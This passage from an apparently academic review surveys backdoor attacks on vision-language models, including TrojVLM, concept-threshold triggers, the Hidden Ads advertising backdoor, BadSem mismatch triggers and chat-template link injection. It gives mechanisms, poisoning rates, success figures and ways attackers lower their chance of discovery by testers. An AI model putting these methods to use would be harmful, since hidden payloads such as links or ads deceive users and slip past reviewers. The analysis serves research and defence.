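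The combined triggers worked as text triggers. The models output the phrase on at least 98.3% of inputs with only the text half, and never with only the image half. Text was the easier signal, so the models did not learn to use the image.

Attackers can try to stop half of a trigger from activating the backdoor by adding training examples that pair that half with a normal answer. For one attack on LLaVA-1.5, these examples cut the attack success rate with text alone from 100% to 0.2%, while the two halves together still worked on 96.8% of inputs. For another attack, they weakened the whole backdoor, and the success rate with both halves fell from 99.2% to 45.6%. When the method works, a tester is less likely to find the trigger by accident.

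### Why the patch works in TrojVLM

A patch trigger has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in BackdoorVLM and about 98% in TrojVLM. TrojVLM's special objective does not seem to explain the difference. In the dissertation's captioning tests on Flickr8k, a plain patch attack without that objective had an ASR of 98.0%, against 97.9% for TrojVLM. TrojVLM did produce better captions, with a CIDEr score of 114.3 against 101.5.

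The poisoning rate explains more of the difference between the two papers' results. TrojVLM's standard rate is 10%, but its ASR was still 97.3% at 5%. In BackdoorVLM, raising the rate from about 1% to 5% made the patch trigger work for this payload, as it did for refusals. The patch's ASR on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0% to 95.5% with the same parts of the model trained, and to 100% when the vision encoder was trained as well. At 5%, the two sets of results nearly agree, although the models and the ways of counting success differ.

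Training control still matters because it lets the attacker set the poisoning rate. Nobody has to approve the data, so VLOOD can use equal numbers of clean and triggered examples. The attacker can also keep the rate low and raise λ, as Shen and colleagues did. A data poisoner can do neither, and poisoned examples are much harder to get past a company's reviewers when they make up 5% of the fine-tuning set than when they make up 1%, so a small patch is a poor choice of trigger for a data poisoner.

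### What is known about links

Most of this research does not test links. VLOOD, BackdoorVLM and the main captioning experiments of Shen and colleagues all use the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection", or a close variant, as a stand-in for the text an attacker would insert. The phrase is safe to publish and easy to count. These experiments show that a model can learn to add a fixed string, and a web address is also a fixed string to a language model.

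TrojVLM provides the best direct evidence, since one of its three payloads is a made-up web address. The dissertation counts only exact matches and reports an attack success rate of 97.5% to 99.7% for the address on BLIP-2, across three captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets. The rates on two other VLMs were 97.9% and 95.6%. The figures for an ordinary sentence were almost the same, so the address was no harder to learn.

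Shen and colleagues tested a dummy address on BLIP-2, using an ordinary concept as the trigger instead of the patch. They poisoned images in which a classifier strongly detected the concept, and compared the address with a single-word payload. The table also includes their results for the stand-in phrase where they report them. The last column, calculated from the percentages, gives the smallest number of test images that could produce both the address and single-word figures, assuming both payloads were tested on the same images.

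| Trigger concept | Web address | Single word | Stand-in phrase | Fewest images that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 6 |
| Skateboard | 100% | 85.7% | not reported | 7 |
| Kid | 88.9% | 61.1% | 88.9% | 18 |
| Sidewalk | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Water | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 4 |

The actual numbers of images may be multiples of these, but they are probably small, because Flickr8k has 1,000 test images and only those in which the concept is strong enough count as triggered. If the dog figure rests on six images, the address appeared in the output for three of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%.

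The table therefore can't show that one concept is a better trigger than another. It also doesn't show a difference between the address and the single word, since each did better on two concepts and they tied on the fifth. The stand-in phrase matched or beat the address on all four concepts where they can be compared. Results for the phrase might therefore slightly overstate how well a link would work, but TrojVLM's much larger tests show no such gap.

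### Links planted through a chat template

The most detailed work on links is on text models, and it changes the model's chat template, not its weights. A chat template is a small program that comes with a model and runs every time someone uses it, converting the conversation into the format the model was trained on. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who downloads an open model, adds a few lines to its template and uploads the file again. When a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, the template inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the developer's system prompt.

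One of the payloads Fogel and colleagues tested was a link to an address that cannot resolve. The hidden instruction made the model write the link openly in the text, hide it in the structure of the answer, or encode it. They report success rates above 80% for links, and the link never appeared without the trigger. The study covers 18 models from seven families, and the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

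The model only has to copy the address from its prompt, whereas TrojVLM's model has to reproduce it from its weights. The attack requires no training, but it is easy to undo by restoring the original developer's template. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not reveal the backdoor, so a check has to cover the whole file, including the template.

An altered template comes with the download, unlike the malicious system prompts discussed earlier, so the developer who installs it may also be a victim. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on classification answers.

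Neither result transfers directly to images. The template in Fogel and colleagues' attack searches the user's text for a phrase, so it can't recognise a dog in a photograph. It could insert a standing instruction and rely on the VLM to recognise the dog, much as the system prompts in *Hidden Ads* did, but those prompts worked well on only one of three models.

### What a link needs that a phrase does not

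Spelling errors matter more in a link than in a phrase, which stays readable, because a misspelled link leads nowhere or to a site that someone else owns. If the model gets each token of an address right with probability r, it gets all k tokens right with probability rᵏ. At r = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 tokens and 74% for 30. TrojVLM's exact-match results are better than that, presumably because a string that never varies is easy to memorise. Spelling seems to be a minor obstacle when the attacker trains the model.

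These experiments use dummy addresses, so they don't test what happens after the model writes a link. A real attacker has to register a domain and keep a site running for as long as people use the model. The address is fixed in the weights of every copy already downloaded, so if the registrar suspends the domain, those copies add a dead link that the attacker can't correct. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and receive the visitors.

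Then someone has to follow the link. The earlier estimate for the recipe app counted only the links shown. The number of visits is

N × q × ASR × c

where c is the share of links that anyone opens. If one user in a hundred clicks, the app's 30,000 links bring the attacker 300 visits. None of these studies measures c. It probably depends on whether the rest of the answer is good, which is the practical reason for TrojVLM's extra term. It also depends on the application. An app that reads its answers aloud would bring c close to zero, while a program that automatically opens every address in the model's output would bring it close to one.

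Finally, a link gives the attacker an advantage over a fixed phrase, because the owner of a web page can change its content at any time. The page can hold real advice on dog care while the model is new and people are testing it, and a false login form six months later. The model's weights and output stay the same, so repeating the original tests on the model would not reveal the change. A reviewer who opened the link before release would have seen only the harmless page.

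## Ordinary image content as the trigger

A trigger concept is an ordinary thing or attribute in an image, such as a dog or the colour yellow. People photograph such things anyway, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger. The attacker changes only the answers in the training data, not the images. A filter that cleans up images will not remove the trigger, because it is part of the image's real content.

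### Concept-Thresholding Poisoning

Shen and colleagues call their version of this attack Concept-Thresholding Poisoning (CTP). To decide which training images contain the concept, the attacker first uses a classifier, a small separate network that gives each image a score g(I) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. A score captures more than a yes-or-no label because a dog, for example, can fill the frame or be barely visible behind a fence. The classifier learns these scores from CLIP, a widely used model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

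The attacker then picks a threshold α and sorts the training examples:

g(I) < α: keep the normal answer y

g(I) ≥ α: use y*, the normal answer with the payload added

Training minimises the same two-part sum as before, with a weight on the triggered half. Most experiments use the stand-in phrase as the payload, though a web address also works.

Suppose the trigger concept is a surfboard and α is 0.9. A photograph of a man carrying a surfboard across a beach scores 0.96, so the attacker adds the payload to its caption. A photograph of two children on the same beach without a surfboard scores 0.03 and keeps its original caption. After training, the model should add the payload when it describes new pictures that contain a surfboard and describe other pictures normally.

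A third photograph, with a surfboard leaning against a distant hut, might score 0.6. This is below the threshold, so training teaches the model to describe the photograph normally and to treat only a conspicuous surfboard as the trigger.

Shen and colleagues set α so that 1% of the training examples lie above it. Most of the concepts they consider appear in 1% to 5% of Flickr8k, but dogs appear in more than 5%, so with a dog as the trigger, at least four out of five dog pictures must keep their normal captions.

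The finished model does not include the classifier, so the VLM has to learn its own version of the boundary, and the two can classify borderline pictures differently. In one variant, Shen and colleagues updated the classifier during backdoor training instead of keeping it fixed. The attack success rate (ASR) was consistently higher, but captions of clean images became noticeably worse.

They also made Grad-CAM maps of a LLaVA model backdoored with a dog as the trigger. Some image vectors that were neutral before the attack concentrated on the dog afterwards. They interpret this as the backdoor taking over unused capacity, but the maps cover only five of 256 vectors, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

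### Switching the trigger concept

To switch the trigger concept from a surfboard to a dog, the attacker sorts the same images by their dog scores, sets a new threshold, moves the payload to the captions of the images above it and trains again. The classifier already covers 100 common concepts, so it needs no changes. The payload can stay the same too. (Making the model call a dog something else is a different attack, because that changes the replacement concept.)

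The switch affects only the newly trained model, so anyone who downloaded the old one still has the surfboard backdoor. Each switch also requires a training run. Shen and colleagues tested only a few concepts on LLaVA because the tests required so much computation.

The attacker can't be sure the new concept will work as well as the old one. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for concrete concepts in BLIP-2, with 1% of the data poisoned and extra weight on the poisoned examples.

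| Trigger concept | Flickr8k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100% | 96.2% |
| Ball | 100% | 94.8% |
| Water | 100% | 86.7% |
| Dirt | 100% | 61.5% |
| Sidewalk | 100% | not reported |
| Beach | 92% | 100% |
| Kid | 88.9% | not reported |
| Snowboard | 86.7% | not reported |
| Woman | 85.7% | not reported |
| Dog | 83.0% | 96.2% |
| Man | 75% | 92.7% |
| Grass | 70% | not reported |

Attributes and small details varied more. On Flickr8k, "yellow" and "button" reached 100%, "wide" 90.2% and "grainy" 87.2%, but "thin" reached only 69.0%, "gray" 51.5% and "curved" 35.7%.

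The attack also worked on question answering, where it made the models output "banana" instead of the right answer. The attack success rate was 82.4% for BLIP-2 and 98.1% for LLaVA.

Of the seven concepts with results on both datasets, three did better on COCO and four did worse. The table therefore doesn't support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that a larger training set such as COCO makes the attack more effective.

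A larger training set does seem to make the backdoor work better on unfamiliar pictures. Across ten concepts, BLIP-2 models backdoored on Flickr8k averaged an ASR of 85% on Flickr30k, a similar but larger collection, and 78% on COCO. The lowest result was 45.2%, for "man" on COCO. Across eight concepts, models backdoored on COCO averaged 95% on each Flickr collection. An attacker can't choose what users will photograph, so these figures are a better guide to real use than the ones in the table.

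### Why some concepts work better than others

How well a concept works as a trigger probably depends partly on how distinctive it looks. Snow tends to cover much of a picture and looks like little else. Yellow is fairly rare in photographs, whereas grey appears in roads, skies and clothes. Nearly every photograph contains a curve, so the images that score highest for "curved" may have nothing in common that the VLM can learn. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

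The threshold may work poorly for common concepts. If a dataset is full of dogs, the threshold cuts through a large group of similar pictures. One dog picture might score 0.91 and get the payload while a nearly identical one scores 0.89 and doesn't, which gives the VLM little basis for telling them apart. With a rarer concept such as a snowboard, the threshold can fall near the real gap between pictures with one and pictures without. The low figures for grass, men and dogs on Flickr8k fit this explanation.

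If the account is right, lowering the threshold should make the attack more successful, because fewer lookalikes would keep their normal captions. Shen and colleagues tried this on BLIP-2 with the concept "uniform", raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 2%, and the ASR rose from 16.7% to 60%. But more poisoned data helps almost any backdoor, so this result doesn't show that the account is right.

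Some of the variation may be chance. If about 1% of Flickr8k's test images lie above the threshold, each figure is based on roughly ten images. The attack would then have succeeded on 7 of 10 for grass (95% confidence interval 40% to 89%) and 10 of 10 for snow (72% to 100%), and these intervals overlap. With 30 images each, the intervals would be 52% to 83% and 89% to 100%, and the difference would probably not be chance. COCO's test set is five times as large, so the 61.5% for dirt is less likely to be chance.

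*Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some support to the idea that conspicuous concepts work best. The researchers also used concrete and abstract concepts on Flickr data, and they found that attack success correlated with the strength of the concept in the image. An ASR measured on the 1% of pictures with the strongest dog concept would then overstate how often the payload appears on dog pictures in general. The abstract mentions a "real-world attack scenario" but doesn't describe it.

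### How practical is CTP?

The trigger is realistic, but the attacker needs a lot of control over training. Without extra weight on the poisoned examples, CTP had an ASR of 0% on LLaVA, so someone who only published a poisoned dataset would have failed in that test. Poisoning more images might help, but Shen and colleagues tested different poisoning rates only on BLIP-2, and with the extra weight in place. On present evidence, CTP therefore looks like an attack for a malicious model provider.

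The success rates also cover only a small part of what a model would receive in use. Shen and colleagues give the example of a test set of 1,000 images in which 30 exceed the threshold. They calculate the ASR for CTP from those 30 alone, but for a patch attack they add the patch to all 1,000 images and measure success across all of them. At an ASR of 83%, CTP would add its payload to the responses to about 25 of the 1,000 original images, while the patch attack would add its payload to none because the original images have no patch.

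For images below the threshold, Shen and colleagues report caption quality but not how often the payload appears. With a dog as the trigger, BLIP-2's CIDEr caption score on Flickr8k fell only from 119.7 to 116.7. LLaVA's score on COCO fell from 137.8 to 118.0, whereas an ordinary patch attack lowered it only to 134.8. Stray payloads could explain some of LLaVA's drop, but the heavy weight on poisoned examples could also have damaged the captions. An attacker might not mind the payload appearing when an image contains a faint dog, but every extra appearance makes discovery more likely.

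Discovery is a serious problem for common triggers. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that a tester sees the payload at least once in m random inputs is

1 − (1 − q × ASR)ᵐ

With q = 3% and an ASR of 83%, a hundred random photographs have a 92% chance of producing at least one malicious output. The tester still has to read the captions or search them for odd text, but a hundred captions isn't much work. An attacker can lower the risk of detection by choosing a rarer concept, which also means fewer victims, or by adding a second condition.

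### Hidden Ads: a topic and a request

Hidden Ads, the advertising attack by Yao and colleagues, takes the second option. Its trigger combines a topic with a request for a recommendation. The topic can appear in the picture or in the question, but the request has to be in the question:

(topic in I **or** topic in x) **and** (x asks for a recommendation)

When the condition holds, the model answers the question properly and then adds a fixed advertising sentence that names a website. Otherwise it just answers. Here is what should happen to four queries if the topic is food:

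| Picture | Question | Topic present? | Request present? | Advertisement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plate of sushi | What is this, and can you recommend something similar? | Yes, in the picture | Yes | Yes |
| A plate of sushi | What is this? | Yes, in the picture | No | No |
| An empty park bench | Can you suggest a sandwich to eat here? | Yes, in the question | Yes | Yes |
| An old television | Can you recommend a newer one? | No | Yes | No |

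The second and fourth queries are difficult because a model could easily learn to advertise whenever it sees food or whenever someone wants a recommendation. Yao and colleagues therefore include both kinds of query in the training data, paired with normal answers.

The second condition makes the attack harder to find. Suppose 3% of the messages to a general assistant involve food and a tenth of those ask for a recommendation. Then q is 0.3%, and even with an ASR of 97%, a test of 100 random messages would reveal the advertisement only about a quarter of the time. In a recipe app, where every picture shows food, q would be far higher, so a model that passed the general test could still advertise often.

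### Results on three models

Yao and colleagues tested InternVL3 (2 billion parameters), SmolVLM2 (2.2 billion) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). They used three topics, each with its own slogan, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer ended with the exact slogan. The table covers the strongest form of the attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the weights. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by the approximate false activation rate. The false activation rates are estimated from the reported precision, which is the share of advertisements that appeared where they should, assuming the test data has the same mix of queries as the training data.

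| Model | Food | Cars | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 97%, about 1% | 86%, about 2% | 94%, under 1% |
| SmolVLM2 | 96%, about 1% | 74%, about 2% | 92%, about 2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97%, about 1% | 73%, about 3% | 92%, about 1% |

The backdoored models answered the questions about as accurately as models fine-tuned the same way without the advertisements, with a difference of no more than three percentage points. A buyer who compared the two on ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect the backdoored one.

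The weaker forms of the attack were less reliable. With only a malicious system prompt, Qwen3-VL advertised in response to 90% of the food queries that met the condition, but 31% of its food advertisements appeared where they shouldn't have. For example, it showed a food advertisement to a user who asked about a fuzzy television picture, because it interpreted a logo on the screen as being about cooking. Its accuracy on the food test also fell from 64% to 50%. Learned prompts brought the ASR for food to between 92% and 94% on all three models, but the ASR for cars ranged from 42% to 79%.

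Cars were the hardest topic almost throughout. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of poisoned examples for cars (12%, against 23.6% for food and 27.7% for animals). That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL also did worst on cars (66%) with the malicious system prompt, an attack that involves no training examples. Perhaps it is harder to tell when a query is about cars because they appear in the background of so many street scenes.

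### What activates Hidden Ads

In a further test, Yao and colleagues gave the InternVL3 model 200 queries of each kind and varied where the food appeared. All but the last kind asked for a recommendation.

| Where the food appears | Share of answers with the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Picture and question | 98% |
| Question only | 87% |
| Picture only | 76% |
| Neither | 2% |
| Neither, and no request | 0% |

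The picture alone was the weakest of the three triggers that should work, which fits other findings that VLMs learn text triggers more easily. The test leaves out an important kind of query, a picture of food with an ordinary question. The main test data includes such queries, and the false activation rate for food there was about 1%.

For the request half of the trigger, the model may have learned only a keyword. Every training question that counted as a request contained a form of "recommend" or "suggest", but people also make requests without those words, such as "what should I cook with this?" or "is there anything better?". Yao and colleagues' tests do not show whether the model responds to the request or to the word. If it responds to the word, Hidden Ads is partly an ordinary text trigger, which could also help explain why a few dozen poisoned examples had such a large effect. The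 attack would then be narrower than its description suggests, though millions of people do use phrases like "can you recommend".

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor transfers to images from other collections, using 1,000 each from Food-101 (food), BDD100K (cars) and AwA2 (animals). Half of the queries met the condition and half did not. InternVL3 and SmolVLM2 had F1 scores, which combine the ASR with precision, of at least 0.99 out of 1 on all three collections.

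These scores are higher than the ones on the original test data. For cars, InternVL3's score rose from 0.87 to at least 0.99, which is surprising because this test should be harder. The choice of pictures probably explains the increase. Every picture in Food-101 shows food, every picture in the animal collection shows an animal, and nearly every driving scene in BDD100K shows a car. A model could therefore score well just by distinguishing questions that contain a request from questions that don't. The results show that unfamiliar pictures of food still activate the backdoor, but not whether it stays inactive when someone asks for a recommendation about an unfamiliar picture of something else.

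### Several topics in one model

With CTP, the attacker trains a new model to change the trigger concept. Hidden Ads can put several concepts into one model, each with its own slogan, so an attacker could presumably sell each topic to a different advertiser. Yao and colleagues trained models with two topics (food and cars) and with all three, and counted an advertisement for the wrong topic as a failure. The attack success rate was 90% to 94% with two topics and 84% to 90% with three. When an advertisement appeared, it matched the topic 92% to 100% of the time.

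Backdooring a model on more than one topic may reduce its accuracy on ordinary questions. InternVL3 answered 82% to 90% of these correctly after fine-tuning on a single topic, but only 43% with two topics and 47% with three. SmolVLM2 fell from 80–90% to 54–57%. Yao and colleagues find little difference between the two-topic and three-topic models, but they report no clean model with the same mixed training, so the drop might come from the extra backdoors or from something else in the mixed data. If the backdoors cause it, a buyer would have a reason to reject the model.

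### BadSem: when the words don't match the picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a mismatch between the picture and the question as its trigger, whereas the triggers so far depend on something being present. A model backdoored with this attack, BadSem, outputs a fixed word when the question mentions a colour or an object that isn't in the picture. For example, it outputs the word when asked about a red curtain if the curtain is white, but answers normally when asked about a red bus if the bus is red. Neither the word "red" nor the white curtain is suspicious on its own, so an inspector who checks pictures and questions separately would find nothing.

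BadSem also needs much less control than CTP does. The attacker only supplies some of the fine-tuning data, and doesn't know which model the developer will train or how. The attacker can create the mismatches by changing either the question or the picture.

Zhong and colleagues tested four models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and Llama families on two sets of questions about images, with 250 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 99.2% and 100% when they changed the question, and between 91.0% and 98.6% when they changed the picture. With only 50 poisoned examples, they report results for object mismatches in the question on two models, where the ASR was still between 89% and 96%.

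With the same number of poisoned examples, a white square in the corner of the image never got above 2.7%. When the square's position varied at random, it reached 87% to 90% on the Llama model and about 80% on one of the two datasets with the larger Qwen2-VL model, but it failed in the other tests. BadSem worked on all four models, perhaps because it builds on a VLM's learned ability to compare words with pictures.

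BadSem's main success rate somewhat overstates how often the attack would work on a user who asks only one question. Zhong and colleagues try several mismatches on each picture, for instance asking about a red, a green and a blue bus, and count a success if any one of them produces the payload. They also calculate a stricter rate that counts every attempt separately, and it rises with the amount of poisoned data.

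With 100 poisoned examples, the payload appeared on at most 1.1% of the supposedly matching questions about objects, but on up to 6.8% of those about colours. Part of the higher rate for colours may come from how Zhong and colleagues chose the matching questions. They searched existing datasets for questions that contain a colour word and treated all of them as matching, so "Is the bus red?" would count as matching even if the bus is blue. If the model produced the payload on such a question, it would be following the attacker's rule correctly, but the result would be counted as a false activation.

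The learned rule seems fairly general. Models that learned it on one dataset had an attack success rate of nearly 99% on the other. When models learned it from altered pictures, altered questions also triggered the backdoor more than 98.7% of the time. Shared pixels can't explain this second result, because altering a question doesn't change the picture.

Zhong and colleagues list everyday situations that could set off the backdoor. A child might call a truck a car, a colour-blind person might name the wrong colour, or a blurry photograph might make a laptop look like a tablet. An attacker with access to a robot's camera could put a coloured filter over the lens, so that the image no longer matches what people tell the robot.

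These situations are plausible, but they make BadSem easy to discover by accident. Developers often check whether a VLM invents things by asking about objects that aren't in the picture, and every such question creates a mismatch between the text and the image. A BadSem model would answer many of them with the same out-of-place word.

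## Making the model name the wrong thing, and changing the target

The payloads described so far add something to an answer or replace all of it with a fixed word. Concept substitution changes only the name of one thing in the picture. The source concept is what the image shows, and the replacement concept is what the backdoored model outputs instead. If the source concept is "dog" and the replacement concept is "cat", a triggered photograph of a dog on a lawn produces an accurate description of the lawn, but with a cat on it.

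A related payload, the perceptual hijack, replaces the whole picture with one picture I* that the attacker chose. The two payloads compare as follows:

substitution: f(T(I), x) ≈ y, with the replacement concept named instead of the source concept

hijack: f(T(I), x) ≈ f(I*, x)

*BackdoorVLM* uses the *Mona Lisa* as the target image, I*. If a user uploads a dog photograph containing the trigger and asks what is notable about the dog's appearance, the model describes a portrait of a woman.

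*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that hijacks a VLM by corrupting only its vision encoder. If the encoder turns a triggered image into roughly the vectors it would produce for I*, the unmodified connector and language model respond much as they would to I* itself. Encoders are expensive to train and developers reuse them, so one corrupted encoder can pass the backdoor to many VLMs. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99%.

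*BackdoorVLM* tested BadVision's code on LLaVA-1.5. The attack succeeded on only 52.7% of triggered images, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same encoder. The test used the benchmark's standard patch, but BadVision normally optimises its own trigger, which may explain much of the gap.

### The car-to-banana test

*BackdoorVLM* tests concept substitution with "car" as the source and "banana" as the replacement. In one example, the backdoored model is asked what has stopped at an intersection and answers that a banana is waiting for the light to change. The attack counts as a success if the answer to a question about a car contains "banana" where "car" should be.

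The table compares this payload with two others at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The first three columns of results are for LLaVA-1.5 and the last is for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Trigger | Added phrase | Perceptual hijack | Car to banana | Car to banana (Qwen2.5-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (three attacks) | 100% | 98% to 100% | 53% to 73% | 18% to 78% |
| Second picture blended into the image | 94% | 94% | 70% | 36% |
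| Small image patch | 0% | 1% | 17%, but 11% without the trigger | 20%, but 8% without the trigger |
| Text and image together | 99% to 100% | 98% to 99% | 36% to 78% | 27% to 56% |

On LLaVA, the text triggers were much less reliable for the swap than for the added phrase. They also lost most of their advantage over image triggers, since the blended picture did about as well.

More poisoned data did not make the concept swap as reliable as the added phrase. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the patch added the phrase almost every time but swapped the concept on only 64.8% of triggered inputs, or 77.1% when the researchers also trained the vision encoder. The highest swap rate in the benchmark is 82.3%.

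Training the vision encoder alone was enough for the refusal backdoor, but it produced the swap on only 41.4% of triggered inputs. The researchers conclude that fine-grained changes in meaning are harder to plant this way.

### Why a swap is harder than a suffix

The amount of altered text can't be the reason, because a hijack changes nearly every word of the answer, and text triggers caused one almost every time.

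A more likely reason is the number of separate decisions the model has to get right. To add a phrase, the model only has to decide, always at the end of the answer, whether to begin it. In a hijack, it also has to change the subject only once, and then it keeps describing the other picture.

In a swap, the source concept can come up anywhere in the answer, and more than once. Each time, the model has to replace the correct word and then go back to describing the real scene. If it makes the swap at each mention with probability s, independently of the others, the probability that it swaps all m mentions is sᵐ. At s = 0.9 and m = 3, that is about 73%. The language model's training also makes the swap harder, because it makes phrases such as "a banana waiting at a traffic light" unlikely.

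Training provides less signal for a swap, too. If a 30-word answer mentions the car once, only that word trains the model to make the swap, and the model would probably have written the other 29 anyway. The training data also includes pictures of cars without the trigger, paired with correct answers, so that the model doesn't call every car a banana.

*BackdoorVLM* does not test these reasons separately, and some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. For example, an answer that says "the red vehicle" has no "car" to replace.

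A simpler experiment suggests that the trigger accounts for much of the difficulty. Shen and colleagues replaced the word for a man, a dog or a beach with arbitrary other words throughout a LLaVA model's training captions, without adding a trigger. The model then omitted the correct word from 98–100% of the captions where it belonged. It only had to learn to stop using the word, whereas a model with a trigger must also learn when to do so. However, an attacker could not easily hide this change, because anyone who uploads a photograph of a dog will discover the fault.

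### Shadowcast, BadToken and C2Attack

Shadowcast (2024) teaches a model the wrong name without false captions. According to *BackdoorVLM*, the attacker slightly changes the pixels in pictures of the replacement concept so that a vision encoder represents them like pictures of the source concept. The captions still look correct to a person, but the model learns to connect the source concept's vectors with the replacement concept's name. Shen and colleagues cite cases in which a model confused Joe Biden with Donald Trump or described junk food as healthy.

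Shadowcast never made a model call a car a banana in the BackdoorVLM benchmark. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to Shadowcast being designed for concepts from similar domains. If that is why, the car-to-banana results may understate how well an attacker could swap two similar things, such as two politicians. Those swaps would also be harder for a user to notice.

BadToken (2025) requires the attacker to control training and can replace words in an answer or add them. Its objective includes a term that keeps the image vectors close to those of a clean model. In the benchmark's version of the attack, "banana" appeared on 25.7% of triggered inputs but also on 20.3% of inputs without the trigger, so the trigger made little difference. The same method produced refusals on 99.9% of triggered inputs. The benchmark used its own triggers and data, so these results may not reflect how BadToken performs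 in its original setting.

C2Attack (2025) uses concepts to poison the data of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP doesn't write sentences, so the attack can only make it choose the wrong label. Shen and colleagues consider C2Attack the closest earlier work to their own. Many VLMs use CLIP's image encoder, so the error might carry over into their answers, but an attack on CLIP as a classifier doesn't show that it does.

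### The unseen-label attack

Besides Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, Shen and colleagues developed an attack that makes a model stop recognising something without training it on altered examples of that thing. In their main experiment, the source concept is a cat, and they remove every example whose caption contains "cat" before planting the backdoor. An inspector who searches that data for mislabelled cats will therefore find none. The attacker must control the training process.

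The attack relies on a temporary layer called a concept bottleneck, which the attacker attaches to the language model. For each word of the answer, this layer converts the model's internal state h into 100 numbers. Each number represents a simple feature, such as "pointed ears", "soft fur" or "long tail":

a = ReLU(W₁h)

word scores = W₂a

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the layer learns. The attack then has four steps:

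1. The attacker trains the layer to write captions from the 100 features, alongside the model's original output layer.
2. The row of W₂ for the word "cat" shows how much each feature contributes to that word, and the attacker selects the features with the largest weights.
3. The attacker trains the model on pictures without cats while pushing the selected features towards zero.
4. The attacker discards the temporary layer and releases the model with its original structure.

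The objective in the third step is

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ₁ D + λ₂ L_layer

where â is a copy of a with the selected features set to zero. The first term suppresses those features. D measures the difference between the word probabilities of the temporary layer and those of the original output layer, so minimising it transfers the suppression to the part of the model that the attacker will keep. L_layer is the ordinary error on the temporary layer's captions, and it stops them from turning into nonsense.

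An attacker can affect how the model recognizes cats without training it on pictures of cats, because other animals share their features. Dogs also have soft fur and long tails, so the attacker can suppress those features using pictures of dogs.

Shen and colleagues trained LLaVA models on three datasets and tested each on pictures of cats from COCO. The attack success rate was 34.1% after training on Flickr8k, 70.5% after Flickr30k and 98.9% after COCO. In the Flickr8k experiment, 98.9% of the captions produced with the temporary layer no longer contained the word "cat", so most of the effect did not transfer to the original output layer.

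They attribute the better result on COCO to its size. Another possible reason is that they trained the temporary layer on the full dataset and removed the cats only for the third step. COCO contains many more cats than the Flickr collections, so the layer had more chances to learn which features distinguish a cat. An attacker with no pictures of cats at any stage might do worse than 98.9%.

### Does the cat become something else?

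For these success rates, Shen and colleagues counted a success whenever a clean model's caption contained "cat" and the backdoored model's did not. The backdoored model's caption didn't have to contain a chosen replacement, so "a kitten on a sofa" would count as a success.

They therefore used another language model to sort the successes into three types. In a substitution the caption names a different thing, in a synonym it uses another word for a cat, and in a disappearance it leaves the cat out. The counts and percentages imply 176 test pictures, so we can calculate the share of all pictures with a real substitution.

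| Training set | "Cat" disappeared | Substitution | Synonym | Disappearance | Substitutions as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 60 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 31% |
| Flickr30k | 124 | 107 | 0 | 17 | 61% |
| COCO | 174 | 126 | 26 | 22 | 72% |

On COCO, the model named something else on 72% of the pictures rather than 98.9%, which is still a strong effect. When Shen and colleagues adapted an ordinary poisoning attack to the same task, the word "cat" disappeared from 49 captions, but the model named something else in only two of them.

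The attack therefore causes confusion, but the attacker doesn't choose the replacement concept. In the examples Shen and colleagues give, cats, zebras and giraffes became dogs, women became men or boys, and a vase became a bouquet of flowers. Dogs may appear so often because they are common in the training pictures. The attack is unsuitable for someone who needs one particular false name, but it could serve someone who only wants a model to overlook a certain thing.

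The results for other words are harder to interpret, because a caption that leaves out a colour can still be correct and the analysis of error types covers only cats. In a Qwen2.5-VL model, "black" disappeared from 98.8% of the captions that should have contained it, and "shirt" from 47.1%.

The suppression also spreads to words the attacker didn't select. After the attack on "cat", the word "mouse" was missing from 80% of the relevant captions, up from 20% in a clean model, and "teddy" from 97%, up from 52%. The rates for "bus" and "balcony" hardly changed. Shen and colleagues suggest that mice and teddies are more closely associated with cats. This gives a tester more chances to find the problem, and because there is no separate trigger, a few photographs of cats might be enough to reveal it.

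### Three ways to vary the target

In all of these attacks, the possible outputs are settled when training ends. Changing the replacement concept from a banana to a bicycle takes a new model, just as changing the trigger concept does. Three other attacks allow more variation:

- MTAttack plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target. It comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAttack*.
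- IAG hides the attacker's chosen target in each image at the time of use. It comes from Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *IAG*.
- Phantasia, the attack by Tran and Nguyen, makes the model answer a hidden question in place of the user's.

The "target" here is whatever the attacker wants the model to output or point to, which is not always strictly a replacement concept.

| Attack | Fixed at training | What can change later | Measured success |
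|---|---|---|---|
| MTAttack | Up to four triggers and the target of each | Which of the planted targets appears, depending on the trigger in the image | 96% to 99% with four targets |
| IAG | How the model responds to altered images | The object the model points to, which the attacker can name separately for each image | 29% to 71% on photographs and 26% to 35% on screenshots |
| Phantasia | The hidden question | The answer, but the picture determines it | 43% to 73% on question answering |

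The success rates aren't comparable, because the three attacks do different things and their researchers define success differently.

### MTAttack: several targets in one model

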